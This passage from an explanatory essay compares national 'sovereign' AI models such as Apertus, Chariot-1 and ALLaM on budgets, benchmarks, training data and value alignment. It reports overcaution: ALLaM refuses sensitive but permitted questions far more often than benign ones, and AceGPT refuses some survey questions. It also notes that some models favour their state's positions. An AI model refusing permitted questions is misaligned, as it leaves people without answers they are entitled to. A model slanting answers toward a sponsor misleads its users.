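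Other programmes have a narrow purpose. Portugal's Amália (Jungco, 2026, *Portugal Launches 'Amália,' an Open-Source AI Model Built for European Portuguese*) addresses a gap between varieties of Portuguese that counts by language don't show. Brazil has about 20 times as many people as Portugal, so a model can be trained on a great deal of Portuguese and still write in the Brazilian variety.

| Model | Who is behind it | How they made it | Main languages |
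|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Switzerland) | Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre | Pretrained from scratch | 1,811 in pretraining, 149 in post-training |
| Chariot-1 (India) | A start-up that the IndiaAI Mission selected | Pretrained from scratch | Indian languages and English |
| Humain M3 (Saudi Arabia) | A company that the state's Public Investment Fund backs | MiniMax, a Chinese company, built it | Arabic |
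| Votee's model (Hong Kong) | A private start-up | Trained for about $250,000 | Cantonese |
| Amália (Portugal) | The Portuguese government | Released as open source | European Portuguese |

Models described as "sovereign" vary widely in how independent they are. The Swiss team trained its own model, using published code that builds on software from the American company Nvidia, while a Chinese company built the Saudi model.

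### What the budgets can buy

Budgets are hard to compare because programmes report them in different units. Votee reports dollars, while India reports hours on GPUs, the processors used to train AI models. By July 2026, India had granted 9.3 million GPU hours to 237 projects.

A common rule of thumb puts these figures on one scale. Pretraining takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, so it needed roughly

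$$6\times(70\times10^{9})\times(15\times10^{12})\approx 6.3\times10^{24}\ \text{operations}.$$

If one GPU performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the run would take 4.4 million GPU-hours. India's whole allocation would cover about two such runs. If it were shared equally, each project would get less than 1% of the compute for one run.

At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the Apertus run would cost about $9 million, excluding salaries, data and failed attempts. Votee's $250,000 would cover 3% of that, so Votee must have adapted an existing model or trained a much smaller one. Gordon puts spending by developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI in the tens of billions of dollars.

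Votee's founder, Pak-Sun Ting, argues that governments don't need the most powerful models. That is plausible for sorting forms or transcribing a police call in Cantonese, but less so for medical advice, where a weaker model makes more mistakes in every language.

### How Apertus compares with general models

Apertus is unusually easy to assess because its developers published its data, code and intermediate versions. The technical report *Apertus* also compares it with many other models. The table shows post-trained models available when Apertus came out in September 2025. SwitzerlandQA, which the team wrote, tests Swiss regional knowledge in English, German, French, Italian and Romansh.

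| Test | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (English) | 69.6% | 87.5% | 86.6% | 77.9% |
| Global MMLU | 62.7% | 77.8% | 77.7% | 61.3% |
| INCLUDE (regional exams, 44 languages) | 58.2% | 71.9% | 70.0% | 52.9% |
| SwitzerlandQA | 67.2% | 74.3% | 70.0% | 62.2% |

Meta's Llama was better at answering questions about Switzerland than the Swiss model was. A Swiss office choosing a model for general questions in 2025 would have done better with Llama.

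The programme's multilingual data may still have helped. Meta and Alibaba release their models' parameters but not their training data. The Apertus team used only openly available data and removed pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, even where an older crawl had already collected them. OLMo 2, an American model with similarly open data but a focus on English, is therefore a fairer comparison. Apertus scored 8 points lower than OLMo in English but 5 points higher on both regional tests. However, OLMo has less than half as many parameters, so some of that advantage may come from Apertus's size.

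Apertus also appears to treat languages more equally than OLMo does, but its advantage over Llama is less clear. In the table, its English score exceeded its Global MMLU score by 7 points, compared with 10 for Llama and 17 for OLMo. But the models reasoned step by step only on the English test, which could widen the gap more for some models than for others. When the team tested the base models and scored both tests by the probabilities of the answer options, the gap was 7.0 points for Apertus, 6.1 for Llama 3.1 70B and 14.5 for OLMo. Even a smaller gap than Llama's would have been of little benefit to a French or Italian speaker, since Llama's average on Global MMLU was higher than Apertus's score in English.

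Apertus did best in Romansh, a national language of Switzerland with about 60,000 speakers. The team assembled roughly 46,000 training examples covering the language's six main written varieties. On a test that scores translations from 0 to 100 by their overlap with a human translation, Apertus 70B scored 37.3 from the Sursilvan variety into German, against 28.0 for Llama. From German into Sursilvan, the scores were 15.2 and 11.9. The programme helped, although Apertus was still much better at translating from Romansh than into it. A company would be unlikely to recover the fixed cost of adding a language with so few speakers, so the Romansh work is a good example of what public money can do.

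The project's website, *Apertus*, describes its models as competitive with top open models of the same size. In an outside assessment, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Ibrahim (2026) reports more than four million downloads and some real uses, but finds that weaknesses on key tasks still limit the models' competitiveness.

### India's shared alphabet

Chariot-1's most interesting contribution is a way of representing Indian-language text for a model. Many Indian scripts have matching letters with different shapes, such as the letter for "ka" in the scripts used for Hindi and Bengali. An ordinary tokenizer treats these letters as unrelated, so it encodes a word shared by Hindi and Bengali as two different words.

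Chariot's method, IndicShift, converts 1,012 characters from 12 scripts into a common set of 350 letters. Related words in different languages can then share tokens, so what the model learns about a word in Hindi can help it in Bengali. According to ministry figures in IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026), Indian text takes up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than with OpenAI's tokenizer, and scores in Indian languages are 5–8% higher for the same amount of computing, with no loss in English or code.

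At best, a passage that took 1,000 tokens would take 400, and the typical saving is smaller. The 5–8% gain is more informative because it holds computing constant, though it comes from the developer's own research.

Chariot-1's language model is small. Faisal (2026) reports in *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages* that the largest version has 11 billion parameters and uses four billion of them for any one token. But the team has released IndicShift as open source, so Google or Anthropic could adopt it. Tamil speakers might eventually benefit more from such adoption than from Chariot-1.

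### How foreign norms enter a local model

A country can own a model that encodes norms from elsewhere. When developers adapt a foreign base model, some of its preferences can survive, as they did in reward models that researchers built on Llama and Gemma and trained on identical comparisons. When developers translate English examples, they also keep the behaviour those examples demonstrate. If an Iranian taxi driver waives the fare in a translated dialogue, the passenger will probably thank the driver and leave, although Iranian etiquette calls for the passenger to insist on paying.

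Another company's model may also write the training examples, and in the experiments with WildChat and Alpaca, the choice of examples determined whether a model took sides on immigration. If a foreign model then judges the answers, training rewards the ones it rates highly.

This can happen even when a country pretrains its own model from scratch, as Switzerland did with Apertus. The model's SFT data has about 4.2 million examples, and roughly one in 80 is specifically Swiss. Nearly all of those teach Romansh or Swiss German, through tasks such as translating a dictionary entry or identifying a regional variety. These tasks improve language skills but don't teach norms. Only 226 examples deal with Swiss principles, while nearly 300,000 come from WildChat, in which OpenAI's models wrote the answers.

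Preference tuning relied on foreign models even more. The team took most of its requests from the collection made for OLMo 2. Two versions of Llama and three of Qwen wrote answers, and Apertus added ten of its own for each request. A Qwen model separated ideologically controversial requests from the rest. A ready-made reward model built on Llama scored the answers to the 380,537 uncontroversial requests. Qwen scored the answers to the 72,698 controversial ones from 1 to 9 on how well they followed a set of Swiss principles.

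Training used ranks instead of the raw scores. The reward for answer $y$ to request $x$ is the share of Apertus's own ten answers, $y_1$ to $y_{10}$, that scored no higher:

$$R(x,y)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\mathbf{1}\left[r(x,y_j)\le r(x,y)\right].$$

Here $r$ is the judge's score, and the bracket counts as 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

This can magnify a slight preference in the judge. Suppose Qwen gives 6.1 to every answer that defends compulsory military service and 6.0 to every answer that opposes it, and five of Apertus's ten answers take each side. A defending answer then gets a reward of 1.0 and an opposing one gets 0.5. A difference of a tenth of a point on a nine-point scale becomes a difference of half the full range of rewards. It is unknown whether Qwen has such preferences on Swiss questions, but its behaviour in disputes involving China is a reason to check.

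Sorting the requests was also difficult. Volunteers at the two universities labelled 800 of them, and the best automatic method agreed with their labels 73% of the time. Pairs of volunteers agreed with each other only 66% of the time, which means that much of the method's error reflects real doubt about what counts as controversial. Still, if a controversial request was put in the wrong group, its answers would have been scored without reference to Swiss principles.

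### The Swiss AI Charter

The principles come from the Swiss AI Charter, which the Apertus team wrote to express values in Switzerland's constitution and political traditions, such as neutrality, consensus and respect for cultural diversity. Its 11 articles cover matters such as accurate answers, preventing harm, personal autonomy and collective decisions.

The team then surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the charter and analysed the answers of the 88% who passed an attention check. Among non-neutral responses, 97.3% agreed that chatbots should follow the principle shown. Including neutral responses lowers the figure to about 91%. The least popular article, on explaining legal or medical matters without giving licensed advice, had 92.6% agreement among non-neutral responses.

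This agreement is unsurprising, since few people anywhere would object to clear, accurate and respectful answers. A survey limited to Swiss residents also can't show whether the charter is distinctively Swiss. When the team asked people to rank the articles, verified facts and sound reasoning came first by a wide margin. Collective decision-making, one of the more recognisably Swiss principles, was among the lower-ranked articles.

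Agreement with general principles also does not settle hard cases. Switzerland permits assisted suicide. If a seriously ill person asks how to arrange it, the charter's article on autonomy supports a helpful answer, while its article on preventing harm may support a refusal. Under the charter, a model should handle such conflicts openly, but Qwen, the judge, still has to choose the answer that does this best, and people in Zurich may weigh the two principles differently.

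The team checked Qwen's reliability as a judge by having it make a good answer progressively worse and testing whether its scores fell accordingly. This shows that Qwen can distinguish a good answer from a worsened one. To find out whether its judgments reflect Swiss priorities, the team could ask residents to choose between two competent answers that resolve a conflict differently, then compare their choices with Qwen's.

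The charter is still an improvement on the usual practice of leaving a model's principles to whoever wrote its training data. Anyone can read it and object to a clause, and the Swiss AI Initiative plans to invite other institutions and the public to revise it.

### Models built for Arabic speakers

If local ownership reliably brings local norms, Gulf models should match regional opinion better than American or Chinese models do. Zahraei and colleagues tested ALLaM from Saudi Arabia, Jais 2 from the United Arab Emirates and Fanar from Qatar. The table shows the average distance between each model's answers and survey answers in 16 Middle Eastern and North African countries, as a percentage of the response scale. A lower number means a closer match.

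| Model | No country named | "Imagine you are" from there | How would an average person from there answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 31.4 | 29.2 | 26.6 |
| Jais 2 8B | 32.4 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Fanar | 30.2 | 27.6 | 26.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.3 | 25.9 | 23.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28.3 | 24.1 | 23.2 |

All three Gulf models were further from local opinion than Llama and Qwen however the question was phrased, but the differences were modest. On a scale from 1 to 10, the gap between ALLaM and Llama is about half a point when the prompt names no country and a quarter of a point when it asks about an average person. The 16 countries also include Iran and Turkey, which these models were not designed for, so the results might be more favourable to them if the comparison were limited to Arab countries.

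ALLaM also had the highest safety tax of the 26 models, with a refusal rate 37.6 percentage points higher on sensitive questions than on benign ones. Fanar's apparent tax of 20.5 points fell to 1.9 after correction, because the automatic judge had misclassified many of Fanar's long, hedged answers as refusals. The correction made little difference to ALLaM's safety tax.

ALLaM's refusals have at least two possible explanations. Its developers may have used safety examples that reflect American ideas about which subjects are dangerous. Or they may have decided that a Saudi model shouldn't discuss homosexuality or religious tolerance at all, in which case the refusals express a local norm, or at least the sponsor's. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations from the refusals alone, but they could do so by comparing the refusals with ALLaM's safety data, or by testing the model on subjects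 that are sensitive in Saudi Arabia but not in the United States.

Arabic training does seem to have taught ALLaM something about differences within the Arab world, even though its average answers were less accurate. Switching from English to Arabic reduced the variation between answers for different Arab countries by 52% in Llama 3.1 8B but by only 23% in ALLaM.

AceGPT, a Saudi-Chinese model with extra training on Arabic text, is a weaker test. Nguyen and Ahmad could not place it on the cultural map because it refused the question about pride in its nationality in all 30 wordings, and refused other questions in some tones. Refusing the nationality question may be reasonable, since the prompts described the model as an average human being but gave it no country.

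As an illustration, the researchers used the midpoint in place of the missing answer. This placed AceGPT near countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Middle Eastern country nearby. They don't treat this position as valid, and AceGPT's other answers were erratic too. Its noise-to-signal ratio on abortion was 5.56, the highest in the study. All the questions were in English, so the result doesn't show how AceGPT would answer someone writing in Arabic.

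Among Chinese models, one Qwen model took China's side in international disputes and DeepSeek was favourable to China's leaders, but researchers found that another Qwen model matched Chinese respondents poorly on everyday values. This may be because developers put effort into the subjects their governments care about and leave the rest to whatever data is available. If so, locally owned models would reflect the state's position on territory long before they reflected ordinary people's views on subjects such as marriage.

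### The case for building one

The strongest argument for a national model is control over supply. A ministry that runs its own model can keep working if a foreign company raises prices, withdraws a model or follows its own government's orders to stop serving the country. Downloading an open model gives much of the same protection, though, because nobody can switch it off remotely. Gordon suggests that countries might combine models, chips and computing from several suppliers and add their own adaptations, so that sovereignty would mean having a choice. Training from scratch adds control over what goes into the model, but most countries still depend on foreign chips to do it.

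Language is a good argument for a national or regional model where the market is too small or too poor to attract a company. Romansh is the clearest case. The argument is weaker for Korean and Cantonese, because companies that build general models already have a commercial reason to serve them. Each language has around 80 million speakers, according to Gordon, and many of them have money to spend. Ting points out, however, that Cantonese speakers need Cantonese in schools, hospitals and police work, where Mandarin is not an adequate substitute.

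The skills people gain from building a model can outlast it. The Apertus report names about 100 people, many of whom now know how to run training on thousands of GPUs. In India, Sarvam has opened some of its tools to others. ANI's *Sarvam AI Launches Platform for India-Centric AI Models* (2026) describes a service that gives companies and government bodies access to Sarvam's base models, datasets and training equipment. A bank that wants a Marathi model could start from Sarvam's work, which lowers the fixed cost of adding the language.

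Public data may spread the benefits further. Anyone can use the Romansh examples that the Apertus team released, including its competitors. If Gemini learns Romansh from these examples, Romansh speakers will be better off, even though Apertus will lose its lead on the translation test.

### The case against

Frontier models improve faster than most public programmes move. The gap between English and Yoruba scores on an exam fell from roughly 31 points to 6 in the about two years between Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 5.5. A government that had started a Yoruba model in 2024 to close that gap might have finished it just as a general model made it unnecessary for many uses. The same money could have paid for several thousand hours of work by Yoruba annotators, and the results could have been open to every developer.

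A small programme also misses out on feedback from users. Someone who downloads Apertus and runs it privately sends nothing back to the developers, so they may have learned very little from four million downloads. Anchisi (2026), in *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant*, reports that the team first gained direct feedback from real-world use in September 2026, a year after the release, when the Swiss company Proton added version 1.5 to its assistant. ChatGPT had years of such feedback by then. Latecomers start with a serious disadvantage if feedback from use makes models much better, but the disadvantage is smaller, and money matters more, if developers learn mainly from paid annotators and checkable answers.

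A national model may also encode the norms of the state rather than those of its people. Officials who pay for a model can ask for favourable answers about the government, and citizens may have less chance to notice if the same model runs in schools and public offices. Saudi citizens can't vote on the policies of a foreign company such as OpenAI either, but they can switch between several foreign models that give different answers. A sovereign model adds to that choice if its use is voluntary, but reduces it if the government makes the model compulsory.

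National programmes meant to close gaps between countries can reproduce those gaps within a country. Chariot's speech generator covers English and ten Indian languages, including Odia, but not Bodo, Santali or Manipuri, although India's constitution recognises all three. Reward models also score barely above chance in these three languages and one other, so their speakers are badly served by both foreign developers and this domestic one. A shared method such as IndicShift may be their best hope, if it covers their scripts.

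Switzerland did better for Romansh, but the language's official status probably helped. Romansh received about 46,000 SFT examples, or roughly three for every four speakers. Swiss German, which millions of people speak every day but rarely write in formal settings, received about 6,000.

### The missing comparison

Most programmes report how their finished model compares with a few rivals on tests they choose themselves. For example, Odisha Diary's *Homegrown AI lab Chariot's new speech model outperforms Google, ElevenLabs* (2026) carries an announcement that Chariot's speech recognition beat every rival tested in the ten most spoken Indian languages. This may well be true, and it would matter to people who can't type easily, but it doesn't show that a national programme was necessary, because Google might have achieved the same with the same recordings.

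The choice of test can also be unfair to a local model. In the Apertus team's results, ALLaM 7B scored 44.4% on INCLUDE and Llama 3.1 8B scored 53.4%. But INCLUDE averages over 44 languages and ALLaM's developers built it for Arabic and English, so an Arabic speaker can learn little from these scores about which model to use.

To find out what local ownership contributes, researchers need versions of one model that differ in a single respect. They could post-train Apertus's published base model once with the charter and once without, using the same requests and number of examples. For a third version, Swiss residents could replace Qwen as the judge of controversial answers. People in Switzerland and neighbouring Austria could then choose between the versions' answers without knowing which was which.

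If both groups preferred the charter version equally, the charter would have made the assistant better but not more Swiss. If only the Swiss preferred it, that would be evidence of local norms. With 1,000 independent choices in each country, chance could move the difference between the two groups by about 4 percentage points, so the study would detect a substantial national preference but could miss a slight one. For other countries, the most important comparison would be between the version judged by humans and the one judged by Qwen. If the human-judged version did no better, a government with little money could write down its principles and use a borrowed model to apply them. If it did much better, the money should go to people who can judge the answers.
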